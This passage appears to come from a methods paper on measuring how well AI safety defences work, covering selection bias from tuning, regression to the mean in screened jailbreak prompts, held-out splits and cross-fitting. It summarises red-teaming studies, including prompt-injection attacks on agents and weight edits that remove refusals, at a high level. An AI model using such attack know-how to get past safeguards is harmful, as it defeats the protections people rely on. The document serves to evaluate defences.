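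The bias from fitting a steering vector is probably smaller than in the coin-toss example, because a difference of averages is less flexible than a trained classifier. A steering defence also has to change what the model writes, which is harder than separating two groups of activations. No simple formula gives the size of the bias, because fitting a vector provides no number $m$ to put into the calculation used for 12 settings.

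### Evidence from machine learning

Researchers usually guard against resubstitution with cross-validation. They hold out one part of the data, build the classifier on the rest, test it on the held-out part, and repeat until they have tested every part. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone first clearly distinguished using cross-validation to choose a model from using it to assess one. Researchers later blurred the distinction by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and reporting that same error as the result.

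Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how this practice affects the error estimate. They simulated datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, and gave each sample 6,000 artificial gene measurements unrelated to its class, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. They generated at least 1,000 datasets for each simulation and tuned two kinds of classifier. For shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average, they tuned one parameter with ten-fold cross-validation. For a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes, they tuned two parameters over a grid, using cross-validation that left out one sample at a time.

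After tuning, the shrunken-centroid classifier had a reported error below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets, and the support vector machine did in 38%. Both classifiers did no better than chance on independent samples. If the 40 predictions were independent, an untuned classifier would have an error below 30% only about 0.3% of the time. This comparison is rough, because cross-validated predictions are not fully independent and their error rate varies more than a binomial formula implies. Still, the gap between 0.3% and 38% leaves little doubt that tuning inflated the results.

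Every score in this experiment came from samples left out of the classifier's training. The bias arose when Varma and Simon picked the lowest of many scores, just as it does when a team picks the best of 12 settings. They chose the two methods because published work had used them in this way. The researchers who proposed the support-vector method had reported only their lowest cross-validated error, with no independent test. When Varma and Simon repeated the whole tuning process inside each round of an outer cross-validation, the estimate came very close to the error on independent data. This held both for the useless measurements and for datasets in which 10 of the 6,000 genes did differ between the classes.

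Tuning on little data can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points from a known distribution, which let them calculate each classifier's true error. They tuned the classifier step by step to lower its cross-validated error. On average, the true error also fell for the first 30 to 40 steps. It then rose slowly while the cross-validated error kept falling, because the later steps fitted accidents of the sample. On one of the datasets, stopping early would have given a clearly better classifier.

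Cawley and Talbot conclude from this that a score used to choose settings needs low variance at least as much as low bias. An estimate that is 5 points too high for every setting still ranks the settings correctly, but a noisy, unbiased estimate can put a bad setting first. They also ran experiments on 13 standard datasets and found that the effects of this kind of overfitting were often as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms. A comparison of two defences could go wrong in the same way if a team tunes one much more than the other.

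### Two cases from AI safety

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether someone has removed a model's safety training. It uses 16 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. The tool takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups as a direction, and measures how far apart the groups lie along it, in standard deviations. It tries a range of layers and keeps the one with the greatest separation. The same 16 pairs thus determine the direction, the layer and the score.

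For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the tool reported a separation of 8.37. Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times and got a bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95, which lies entirely below the reported value. Messenger attributes this to choosing the direction that best separates the particular pairs used, and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. The tool passes a model if its separation is above 3.5. Six of the seven models with ordinary instruction training passed the harmful-content test, but four of those six would fail under the recommended rule.

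The explanation is plausible, but the bootstrap is an imperfect way to test it. Each resample is drawn with repeats from the same 16 pairs, so it can't show how well the direction separates new pairs. For two models without safety training, the reported values of 0.69 and 0.48 lay below their intervals, which upward bias cannot explain. Because the procedure gave these models low scores, selection alone is unlikely to explain the large separations in safety-trained models. Messenger suggests choosing the direction by cross-validation in future versions, which would measure the bias more directly.

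In a second study, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) chose defences from a list of 220 but scored them on a new sample. Each defence was a single example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 development models, they tried all 220 on 99 attack prompts and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate.

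The lowest attack success rate measured among 220 candidate examples can be far below the true rate for that example. Suppose all the examples had a true rate of 20% and their outcomes were independent. The best one would have an expected measured rate of about 10% on 99 prompts, so it would seem to halve the risk compared with a typical example. Helm and colleagues avoided most of this problem by applying the best examples to other models and scoring them on a sample of 550 attacks. They do not state whether the 550 include any of the 99 tuning prompts, but at least 451 must be new. If they drew the two samples independently from the same pool, only about 31 prompts would be in both.

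On the larger sample, a defence tuned on a randomly chosen development model did not do significantly better on other models than examples picked at random from the 220. Part of the winner's lead may have been luck on the 99 attacks, or the lead may have been real but specific to the development model. The design can't separate these explanations. Tuning clearly helped in a second experiment, where all the systems were copies of one model with different system prompts. The tuned defences beat random examples on 87% of those systems.

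### Prompts that fail once by luck

A benchmark prompt doesn't have to be either safe or vulnerable. If the model samples its responses at random, each prompt $i$ has some probability $p_i$ of causing a failure on any one run. Suppose that, of the 200 prompts, 25 cause a failure 90% of the time and the other 175 cause one 10% of the time. A team that runs the undefended model once on each prompt should expect

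$$25\times0.9+175\times0.1=22.5+17.5=40$$

failures. It has its 40 vulnerable prompts, but 17.5 of them, on average, are prompts that the model usually handles safely. If the team runs the undefended model again on the 40, it should expect

$$22.5\times0.9+17.5\times0.1=22$$

failures. The other 18 prompts look repaired although nothing has changed. A defence that does nothing at all would therefore have an apparent success rate of $18/40=45\%$.

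This is an instance of regression to the mean. When people select items for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be less extreme, because the luck doesn't repeat. The general formula follows from the same reasoning. A single run selects a prompt with probability $p$, and the prompt then fails a second time with probability $p$, so the share of selected prompts that fail again is $E[p^2]/E[p]$. A useless defence has an apparent success rate of

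$$1-\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[p]}$$

The inflation is zero only if every prompt either always fails or never fails. It is largest when most failures come from prompts that rarely fail.

There is good evidence that failure probabilities differ between prompts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two models repeatedly with 159 harmful requests. They modelled the failure probabilities as a beta distribution to predict how often an attacker succeeds when given many attempts. One baseline treated each request's failure rate over 100 attempts as its true rate. In one case it predicted that 77% of requests would produce at least one failure in 1,000 attempts, while the beta model predicted 89% and the real figure was 93%. The baseline's prediction was too low because it gave requests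 with no failures in the 100 attempts no chance of producing one later. Screening makes the opposite mistake when it treats a prompt with one failure as one that always fails.

If the failure probabilities follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, the apparent success rate of a useless defence works out to

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, which gives an average failure probability of 9%. A defence that does nothing would then seem to succeed on 74% of the prompts found by a single screening run. Feng and colleagues report that common attacks often have $\alpha<1$ and $\beta<2$. For values in that range, the formula gives an apparent success rate anywhere from almost zero to two-thirds, so a team can't assume that the inflation is small without measuring it.

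Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word, may only hide the problem by making repeated runs nearly identical. Any defence that alters the input or the activations can still change the outcome on a borderline prompt, even if it has no protective effect in general.

### Why splitting the prompts does not help

Suppose the team divides its 40 screened prompts at random, tunes on 24 and keeps 16 for the final score. The 16 contain the same mixture as the 40: on average, nine prompts that fail 90% of the time and seven that fail 10% of the time. A useless defence is expected to succeed on

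$$9\times0.1+7\times0.9=7.2$$

of them, which is again 45%. Cross-fitting gives the same result. Every prompt in every part entered the set by failing once, so no part is free of the luck.

If none of the 12 settings had any effect, each would still have an expected score of 45% on the 40 prompts, and the best would score about 53%. Scoring the best setting on held-out prompts removes the 8 points added by tuning but not the 45% produced by screening.

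The estimand defined earlier is the probability that a setting prevents a failure given that the undefended model fails. For a useless defence and a single screening run, that probability really is 45%, so the 45% estimate is unbiased, and a confidence interval computed on held-out prompts would cover the true value at its nominal rate. But this probability mixes the effect of the defence with the model's own variability. A better interval can't separate the two, so the team has to measure a different quantity.

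### Remedies for screening

The most direct remedy is to rerun the undefended model on the screened prompts when testing the defence, and to compare the two sets of new results. The first run is then used only to select the prompts. In the example, the expected number of failures would be 22 both with a useless defence and in the new undefended run, so the comparison would correctly show no effect.

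Keep $Y(0)$ for the screening outcome and let $Y'(0)$ be the outcome of the fresh undefended run. The proportional reduction in failures is

$$1-\frac{P(Y(s)=1\mid Y(0)=1)}{P(Y'(0)=1\mid Y(0)=1)}$$

A defence that halves every prompt's probability of failure leaves 11 expected failures on the 40 screened prompts, so the ordinary defence success rate is 72.5%. Compared with the 22 failures in the fresh undefended run, the reduction is 50%, which matches the defence's true effect. The defended run and the fresh undefended run use the same prompts, so the McNemar test and the Bonett–Price interval can be applied to the paired results.

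The team must not use the fresh run as another filter. If it dropped the 18 prompts that did not fail again and scored the defence on the remaining 22, it would be using prompts selected for failing twice, and a useless defence would still appear to succeed on 16% of them.

A fresh run is the simplest case of splitting by generation, which means using some of a model's responses to make a choice and different responses to measure the result. A team could draw three new responses without the defence for each of the 40 screened prompts. It would expect 66 failures among the 120 responses, and the failure rate across all 120 would be a steadier baseline than the rate from a single run. The responses still come from only 40 prompts, so the team must not treat them as independent when it calculates a confidence interval.

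Researchers can use the same technique when they choose among candidates. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) looked for irrelevant details, such as a list of animals, that push a model towards a particular answer. For reasoning models, they shortlisted the most promising prompts, drew fresh samples to pick a winner, and reported the winner's probability from another 100 generations. New generations are enough because their claim is about what the model does on that prompt.

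Splitting by generation doesn't remove the inflation from tuning when a defence is meant to work on other prompts. Suppose each of the 12 settings always gives the same result on a given prompt. Rerunning the winning setting on the same 40 prompts would reproduce its score exactly. That score would average 72%, but the setting's success rate on new prompts would still be 60%. A team that tunes on screened prompts therefore needs new prompts to remove the inflation from tuning and new undefended generations to remove the inflation from screening.

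A team can also make the screening rule stricter. If it keeps only prompts that fail three times in three runs, it retains about 18 of the 25 that usually fail and almost none of the other 175. It can drop a prompt as soon as the model handles it safely, so the extra runs cost little. Several rules compare as follows:

| A prompt counts as vulnerable if it fails | Expected undefended runs | Prompts kept | Share that fail again | Apparent success of a useless defence |
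|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in three runs | 502 | 72 | 38% | 62% |
| In a single run | 200 | 40 | 55% | 45% |
| Twice in two runs | 240 | 22 | 84% | 16% |
| Three times in three runs | 262 | 18 | 89% | 11% |

Under the first rule, more runs can inflate the success rate further. Nguyen and colleagues found many more vulnerable requests by drawing 100 responses to each, but a request that failed only once in 100 responses will probably look repaired on the next attempt.

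The strictest rule doesn't remove all the bias, since even the worst prompts in the example fail only 90% of the time. It also leaves fewer than half as many prompts as a single run. With 11 successes in 18, the Wilson interval is about 41 percentage points wide. Under this rule, the result describes only prompts that fail almost every time. A defence might do better or worse on prompts that fail occasionally, and these can matter a great deal if attackers can try repeatedly. The fresh undefended run seems the better default because it keeps all 40 prompts and takes 40 runs, and a team can combine it with a stricter rule.

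The team can also skip screening, run the undefended and defended models once each on all 200 prompts, and compare the two attack success rates. No prompt is then selected because of its result, so a useless defence has an expected effect of zero. This takes 400 runs, while screening with a fresh baseline takes 280 (200 to screen, 40 undefended and 40 defended). For the defence that halves every failure probability, the expected reduction is about 3.5 times the standard deviation from run-to-run variation under either design. The full comparison also counts any prompts that the defence makes worse, which the screened comparison largely leaves out.

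## Held-out splitting and the confirmatory interval

Held-out splitting is the most direct way to remove the inflation from tuning. It gives the team a valid confidence interval for its chosen defence, but the interval is wider and the team has fewer prompts for making the choice.

### The procedure

1. Screen the benchmark with the undefended model to find the vulnerable prompts.
2. Divide these at random into tuning prompts and held-out prompts, keeping related prompts on the same side.
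3. Choose a defence using only the tuning prompts.
4. Write down the chosen setting, the judge, the measure of success and the interval method, and change none of them afterwards.
5. Run the defence once on the held-out prompts, along with the fresh undefended run that corrects for screening, and compute the interval.
6. Report the result, whatever it is.

Related prompts must stay on the same side of the split, because a defence tuned on one wording of a request may recognise another. *CounterSteer* tested on attack templates that were meant to be absent from its development data. A later review found that 12 of the 52 prompts in one test differed from a development template only in letter case or a single space. The main result still includes these 12, because removing them after the test would have changed the plan. They seem to have made little difference. On one model, the attack succeeded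 on none of the 12 and on one of the other 40.

Researchers do not always use "held-out" in this strict sense. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of building steering vectors and tests the vectors on held-out questions, meaning questions that were not used to build them. It then searches over layers and steering strengths and reports the best score on those questions. Ye and colleagues describe this score as a measure of steering potential, which is reasonable for their comparison. As an estimate of how the winning vector would do on new questions, however, it has the same upward bias as the best score among the 12 settings.

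### Why the interval is valid

Let $A$ be everything that went into the choice: the tuning prompts, the results on them and any judgement or luck along the way. Let $\hat s$ be the setting that the team chose, and let $X$ be its number of successes on $n_B$ held-out prompts. Once $A$ is known, $\hat s$ is a fixed setting. The held-out outcomes are independent of $A$, so knowing $A$ doesn't change their distribution, and they are ordinary binomial data:

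$$X\mid A\sim\text{Binomial}\bigl(n_B,\theta(\hat s)\bigr)$$

Now take an interval $C(X)$ whose coverage is at least 95% for every possible true rate. It follows that

$$P\bigl(\theta(\hat s)\in C(X)\mid A\bigr)\ge0.95$$

This holds for every $A$, so it also holds on average over all of them.

The proof does not depend on how the team chose the defence, whether it compared 12 settings or 12,000, fitted a steering vector, or rewrote a system prompt by hand. The coverage guarantee is exact for the Clopper–Pearson interval and approximate for Wilson's.

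The proof requires that the defence be chosen without any information from the held-out prompts. Someone who writes a system prompt after reading those prompts, or the undefended model's responses to them, has used the prompts for tuning, even without running the defence on them.

### What splitting costs

Suppose the team in the running example splits its 40 vulnerable prompts into 20 for tuning and 20 held out. The setting that scores best of the 12 in tuning will average about 77% on the tuning prompts but 60%, its true rate, on the held-out prompts. The held-out Wilson interval misses the true rate 3.7% of the time, compared with 17% when the team uses all 40 prompts both to choose the setting and to compute its interval.

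Halving the number of prompts widens the interval at a 60% score from 29 to 39 percentage points. The narrower interval would be valid only if the team had picked its setting before seeing any results.

Splitting also means choosing a defence on less data, which matters when the settings differ in quality. Suppose that one setting truly succeeds on 80% of vulnerable prompts and the other 11 on 60%. The binomial formula gives the chance that the team finds the better setting, with ties broken at random:

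| Tuning prompts | Held-out prompts | Chance of choosing the 80% setting | Average true rate of the choice | Width of the Wilson interval at a 60% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 41% | 68% | 33 points |
| 20 | 20 | 62% | 72% | 39 points |
| 30 | 10 | 76% | 75% | 52 points |
| 40 | 0 | 85% | 77% | no held-out interval |

Starting from an equal split, moving ten prompts from the held-out part to the tuning part raises the average true rate by about 3 points and widens the interval by about 13. Moving ten the other way lowers the average true rate by about 4 points and narrows the interval by 6. An equal split looks sensible here, but the best division depends on the purpose. A team that mainly wants a good defence should tune on more prompts, while one that must support a safety claim should hold more back. If the settings barely differ, tuning gains little, and most of the prompts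 can be used for the final score.

The team can also hold out new prompts instead of existing ones. It could tune on all 40 and screen another 100 benchmark prompts, which would yield about 20 additional vulnerable prompts for the final score. This avoids both drawbacks if suitable prompts exist and screening them takes little effort.

### What ends confirmatory status

An interval is confirmatory if the team computed it once, following a plan fixed in advance, on data not used to choose the defence. Well-intentioned teams often break one of these conditions.

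One way to lose the benefit of held-out prompts is to use them for tuning. Suppose a team gets a disappointing held-out score and then scores another of its 12 settings on the same 20 prompts. If both settings have a true rate of 60% and the team reports the better score, the expected result is about 66%.

Changing a threshold has the same effect. Say the defence is a filter that blocks requests with a risk score above 0.80, and it stops 12 of the 20 held-out attacks. The team notices that four of the missed attacks scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so it lowers the threshold to 0.75 and reports 16 of 20. The lower threshold may well be better, but the team chose it because of those four prompts, so it needs new prompts to measure how well the threshold works.

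Replacing the judge is harder to avoid, because judges make mistakes that need correcting. But a team may look for mistakes only when it dislikes the score. A rule written beforehand can prevent this. *CounterSteer* used a judge model to measure whether its defence spoiled ordinary answers, and mixed control pairs into every batch. The judge had to rate identical pairs as equivalent at least 98% of the time and recognise deliberately damaged ones at least 95% of the time. If a batch failed, its results were void whatever they showed. Three batches failed because of faults in how the damaged pairs had been made. The repair changed only those pairs, not the judge's instructions.

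Departing from the plan doesn't invalidate earlier results. In the filter example, the interval for 12 in 20 is still a valid confirmatory interval for the threshold of 0.80. The team can report it alongside the 16 in 20, as long as it labels the second figure as exploratory.

A team can also plan to test more than one finalist on the held-out prompts. If it tests two and computes a 97.5% interval for each, the chance that either interval misses the true success rate is at most 5%, so the team can choose between the finalists afterwards. For 12 successes in 20, the 97.5% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 80%, about 5 points wider than the 95% interval.

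Readers usually have to trust that the plan came first. *CounterSteer* comes with files that fix the splits, settings and hypotheses, and with run logs that show the order of events, but no outside party recorded the dates. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), which studies a different defence, registered rules before the measurements they governed but allowed dated amendments. This is weaker than a plan that cannot change, but readers can see what changed and when.

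### Reusing the held-out prompts

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm that lets researchers use the same held-out data many times without accessing them directly. For each setting the researchers propose, the algorithm compares the setting's scores on the tuning data and the held-out data. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns only the tuning score, so the researchers learn almost nothing about the held-out data. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. When the budget runs out, the held-out data are no longer safe to use.

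The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics that reveal very little about any single record. If no answer depends much on any one held-out record, researchers can't easily tune their defence to chance features of that sample.

The method works well with thousands of records but is of little use with 20 prompts. One prompt changes a 20-prompt score by 5 percentage points, so noise must be several times that size to hide its influence, which is more than the score's standard error of 11 points.

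The threshold is also a problem. If a setting has a true rate of 60%, its scores on two sets of 20 prompts differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The best of 12 such settings has a tuning score about 17 points too high on average. A threshold large enough to ignore ordinary chance differences would also ignore most of the inflation it is supposed to catch. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 held-out records in their main demonstration, where chance differences are below one point. With a few dozen prompts, it is better to plan one or two looks at the held-out set and then stop.

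### The luck of the split

A valid interval can still depend heavily on which prompts are held out. Suppose a setting succeeds on 24 of the 40 vulnerable prompts. If the team holds out 20 at random, the held-out score has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points from the split alone. Scores of 50% and 70% would both be unremarkable, even though the defence, prompts and responses are the same.

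The team could also mislead itself by trying ten random splits and reporting the highest held-out score, which would average about 72% for this setting. That is about as much inflation as choosing the best of 12 settings on all 40 prompts. The team can prevent this by writing the random seed for the split into its plan.

An analysis can also use many splits and combine them by a fixed rule. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2009), in *p-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, studied a similar problem, in which researchers select variables on one half of their data and test them on the other. They called the dependence on a single split a "p-value lottery". To reduce it, they repeat the split many times and use twice the median $p$-value.

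The factor of two makes up for the fact that the splits reuse the same data. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. In any one split, the chance of a $p$-value at or below $\alpha/2$ is at most $\alpha/2$, so the expected share of splits with such a $p$-value is also at most $\alpha/2$. The median can be that low only if at least half the splits are. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average,

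$$P\bigl(\text{median}\le\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\bigr)\le P\bigl(\text{share}\ge\tfrac12\bigr)\le\frac{\alpha/2}{1/2}=\alpha$$

Twice the median $p$-value is therefore a valid $p$-value, however strongly the splits depend on each other. For example, a team might test whether its defence succeeds on more than half of vulnerable prompts. If the median held-out score is 15 in 20, the median one-sided $p$-value is 0.021, and the corrected one is 0.041. Meinshausen and colleagues also let researchers search for the most favourable quantile instead of fixing the median in advance. If the search goes down to the 5% quantile, the corrected $p$-value must be multiplied by a further factor of about four.

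Chernozhukov, Demirer, Duflo and Fernández-Val (2018) extended the idea to intervals in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. They compute an interval in every split and report the median lower limit and the median upper limit. The argument above applies to each limit, so the chance of a miss can be up to twice that of a single interval. To guarantee 95% coverage, a team must use 97.5% intervals within the splits. Repeated splitting makes the result less arbitrary, but the interval is wider. If the typical held-out score is 12 in 20, the combined interval is about 44 percentage points wide, compared with 39 for one split.

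The combined interval is also harder to interpret, because different splits may choose different settings. If the chosen settings all have the same true rate, the interval covers that rate. Otherwise, the simple proof guarantees only that the interval overlaps the range from the lowest to the highest of their true rates. That may be enough for judging a tuning method, but a team that must deploy one particular setting is probably better off with a single split and a published seed. Cross-fitting also uses several splits, but it pools the held-out results from all the parts into one score.

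### Results that held up and results that did not

Recent studies show how much results can change between selection and confirmation. The challenger that *CounterSteer* rejected had looked better than the existing defence on all the development data. On web pages where an attacker tries to change a detail of a legitimate action, the attack success rate was 6.3% with the challenger and 12.6% with the existing defence ($p=0.031$). The challenger also halved the rate on a benchmark of agent tasks, from 6.8% to 3.4%. The search for this model's defence had covered at least 16 steering directions, 16 strengths and 20 combinations or variants, so there were many options to select from.

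The plan was to test both versions once on held-out prompts, with no reruns. This time the attack on web pages succeeded on 4 of 24 prompts with the challenger and 1 of 24 with the existing defence. The challenger also did worse on two other sets, so it was not adopted.

The decision not to switch followed the plan, but the evidence that the challenger is worse is weak. Even if the one prompt that got past the existing defence also got past the challenger, the exact McNemar test would give $p=0.25$ for the web-page result. In a separate run on all 52 held-out prompts of that type, the attack success rate with the existing defence was 13.5%, close to the challenger's 16.7%. The challenger's lead did not carry over to new prompts, which was reason enough to keep the existing defence.

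The same held-out prompts served both to choose between two versions of the defence and to certify the chosen one. The existing version was chosen partly because it did well on these prompts, so its certified score may be slightly too good. With only two candidates, the bias is probably small.

The same paper also reports a planned held-out test on the model Gemma-4-31B, using documents, attack wordings and framings that were all absent from fitting and tuning. Attack success fell from 96.2% to 3.8%, or 2 of 52 prompts. The test succeeded because 3.8% is below the 5% target, but the Wilson interval is less reassuring because it extends to 13.0%.

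In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich chose among versions of a defence for models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can edit such a model's weights so that it stops refusing. The defence trains the model so that, after this attack, it answers hazardous requests fluently but with a serious error. Success is measured by the share of these answers that a judge model rates as fatally flawed. To pass, a defended model had to reach a share of 40%, refuse at least 85% of harmful requests before the attack, and stay within limits on the loss of ordinary helpfulness and mathematical ability.

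Russinovich consulted the validation prompts repeatedly to choose a version for each model, then scored the chosen version on other prompts:

| Model | Score on validation prompts | Score on confirmation prompts | Confirmation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2% | 22.5% | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 51.5% | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.4% | 70.0% | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 92.6% | 50 |
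| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 63.2% | 100 |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 78.7% | 100 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7% | 57.9% | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1% | 52.3% | 100 |

The confirmation scores are only about one point lower on average, and five of the eight are higher. Selection bias was probably small because the candidates were a few successive versions from the same training run and because the helpfulness limit ruled out some of the highest-scoring ones.

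The estimated benefit for gpt-oss-20b fell substantially, which the average does not show. Even without the defence, 45% of this model's answers to the validation prompts were fatally flawed after the attack. The defence seemed to add 27 points on those prompts, but it added only 13.5 on the confirmation prompts. The interval for the original estimate ran from 12 to 43 points, so chance could explain the difference, but a reader who had seen only the first estimate would have expected twice the benefit.

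The confirmation sets also differ in quality. For most models they were test prompts fixed in advance. Nobody inspected the individual results on these prompts before the final score, but the results did count towards some of the totals used for the pass criteria. Gpt-oss-20b had no fixed test prompts available and gemma-4-31B had only four, so Russinovich used 100 prompts that had never belonged to any split. The cleanest case is Qwen3.8-27B, which was released after the training method and test set were final and had its own new set of 100 prompts.

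Some of the pass criteria applied only to point estimates. To limit lost helpfulness, one criterion allowed the rate at which a model declined harmless requests to rise by at most 10 percentage points. Two models passed with a rise of 8.5 points, but their intervals extended to about 11. A plan should therefore specify whether the estimate or the whole interval has to meet the threshold.

Researchers who have already used their test data too often can still draw new data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, studied software that disguises a company's prices and costs before sending them to a cloud language model. They measured how much more often the model's provider could work out the company's profit margins after 16 disguised queries than after one. Because they had run their attacks on the test companies several times during development, they froze the attack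 method, generated 300 new synthetic companies and repeated the main analysis on the first 60.

With the standard attack, every reported gain except one reappeared on the new companies. The exception was for one disguise at its strongest privacy setting, where the gain fell from 8.3 points (interval 2.2 to 15.0) to 4.4 points (interval −3.3 to 12.2). A stronger attack on another disguise gained 30.0 points in recovering margins on the original companies and 22.8 on the new ones. Its gain in recovering unit costs did not replicate, falling from 17.2 points to −2.2.

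Li and colleagues generate companies with a program, so they can easily produce new ones. Because the new companies come from the same program as the old ones, the check can reveal overfitting to the original sample but not errors in the program's assumptions. The team varied those assumptions separately.

In another part of the study, Li and colleagues tested whether a language model that also read the text around the numbers could recover more. They ran this part only once on the test companies. Beforehand, they fixed two outcomes and required a clear improvement with both language models. Only one model showed a clear improvement, of 2.4 points on one of the two outcomes, so they reported that their criterion had not been met.

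## Cross-fitting step by step

With an equal held-out split, the team in the running example chooses a defence on 20 vulnerable prompts and scores it on the other 20. Cross-fitting uses all 40 prompts for both choosing and scoring. The team splits the prompts into parts and rotates which part it holds out for scoring. It never scores a defence on a prompt it used to choose that defence, which removes the inflation from tuning. But the 40 results are no longer independent, and the pooled score describes several defences instead of one.

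### The algorithm

Cross-fitting needs a fixed procedure that takes a set of prompts and returns one setting. An example is "run all 12 settings, keep the one with the most successes, and break ties in favour of the lower-numbered setting". In the pseudocode below, CHOOSE stands for this procedure.

```
Input: n vulnerable prompts, number of folds K, procedure CHOOSE

divide the prompts at random into folds F[1], ..., F[K]
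for k = 1 to K:
    s[k] = CHOOSE(all prompts outside F[k])
    for each prompt i in F[k]:
        run the model on prompt i under setting s[k]
        success[i] = 1 if the judge finds no failure, otherwise 0
score = (success[1] + ... + success[n]) / n
s_final = CHOOSE(all n prompts)

Output: score, s[1], ..., s[K], s_final
```

As with a held-out split, related prompts must stay in the same fold, and the team still needs a fresh undefended run to correct for screening. The team normally deploys the defence `s_final`.

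With five folds, the team makes each choice on 32 prompts and scores it on the remaining eight. Suppose that settings 4 and 9 are well ahead of the other ten, and that each succeeds on 28 of the 40 prompts. The results might look like this:

| Fold left out | Setting 4 on the other 32 | Setting 9 on the other 32 | Setting chosen | Its successes on the left-out 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 5 |
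| 2 | 24 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 21 | 24 | 9 | 4 |

The pooled score is 24 out of 40, or 60%, although both settings succeeded on 70% of the full set. Setting 4 had its two best results, 7 out of 8 each, on folds 3 and 5. Leaving out either fold lowers its total on the remaining prompts, so setting 9 wins and setting 4's result on the left-out fold isn't counted. The pooled score therefore tends to exclude luck that helps a setting win on the full set.

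Testing 12 fixed settings on 40 prompts takes 480 runs. After that, cross-fitting is only arithmetic, because the team can read every choice and score from the stored results. A fitted defence takes more compute. If the team computes a steering vector from the prompts, it has to compute a new vector for each fold and run the model with it.

### Where the term comes from

The term "cross-fitting" comes from work in econometrics by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues on double machine learning. Their paper first appeared as *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), and the *Econometrics Journal* published it in 2018. It deals with studies in which researchers want to estimate one number, such as the effect of a treatment, but must first estimate other quantities, called nuisance parameters, such as how the outcome depends on each person's background. If they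 fit the nuisance parameters with a flexible machine-learning method and then estimate the effect on the same people, overfitting in the first step distorts the second. Cross-fitting prevents this by estimating the nuisance parameters for each fold from the other folds.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, pair cross-fitting with a Neyman-orthogonal score, a formula for the effect that small errors in the nuisance parameters barely change. According to *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), the combination is as precise in large samples as if researchers knew the nuisance parameters exactly. In its simulations, cross-fitting without an orthogonal score brought little benefit, and an orthogonal score without cross-fitting often gave unreliable intervals.

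That guarantee doesn't apply to the choice of a defence, because the chosen setting is not a nuisance parameter. If the team picks a setting whose true success rate is 10 points lower, the quantity it measures also falls by 10 points. Only the rotation of the folds carries over, so the team needs another justification for its confidence interval.

Cross-fitting uses the same rotation as cross-validation, but applies it to the whole procedure of choosing a setting. Cross-validating each of the 12 fixed settings would leave the highest score as inflated as before, because each setting's average over the folds is just its ordinary score on the 40 prompts. If the choosing procedure itself uses cross-validation, for example to pick the strength of a fitted steering vector, the arrangement is nested cross-validation. Varma and Simon used it when they repeated all their tuning inside an outer loop.

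Cross-fitting can also substitute for a second dataset. The method in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) groups patients using a rule that must be learned from independent data. When researchers have no such data, they learn the rule for each fold from the other folds, which Liang and Wu describe as creating pseudo external data.

### Every step that uses the prompts belongs inside the loop

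Anything the team learns from the prompts has to be learned within CHOOSE, separately for each fold. Suppose the team first picks the best of the 12 settings on all 40 prompts, then runs the loop with only that setting on the list. Every fold then uses the same setting, and the pooled score averages 72%, the same as without cross-fitting. If the team uses all 40 prompts to shortlist several settings, the leak is smaller but the score is still too high.

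Leaks are harder to notice in a fitted defence. A team might compute a steering vector from all 40 prompts and cross-fit only its strength, so each left-out prompt has already influenced the vector. The same problem arises if the team uses the full set to pick the layer, set a filter's threshold or remove prompts that gave odd results.

*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) shows how misleading partial cross-fitting can be. Training the same image classifier twice gives slightly different accuracies, so comparing two models requires repeated runs. Huang trained three kinds of model on three datasets, 50 times each, and tried to use the training logs to narrow the confidence intervals. If runs with a low loss early in training usually end with a high accuracy, subtracting the part of the accuracy that early loss predicts removes some of the variation between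 runs. Huang used five-fold cross-fitting for this adjustment, estimating its size on 40 runs at a time and applying it to the other ten.

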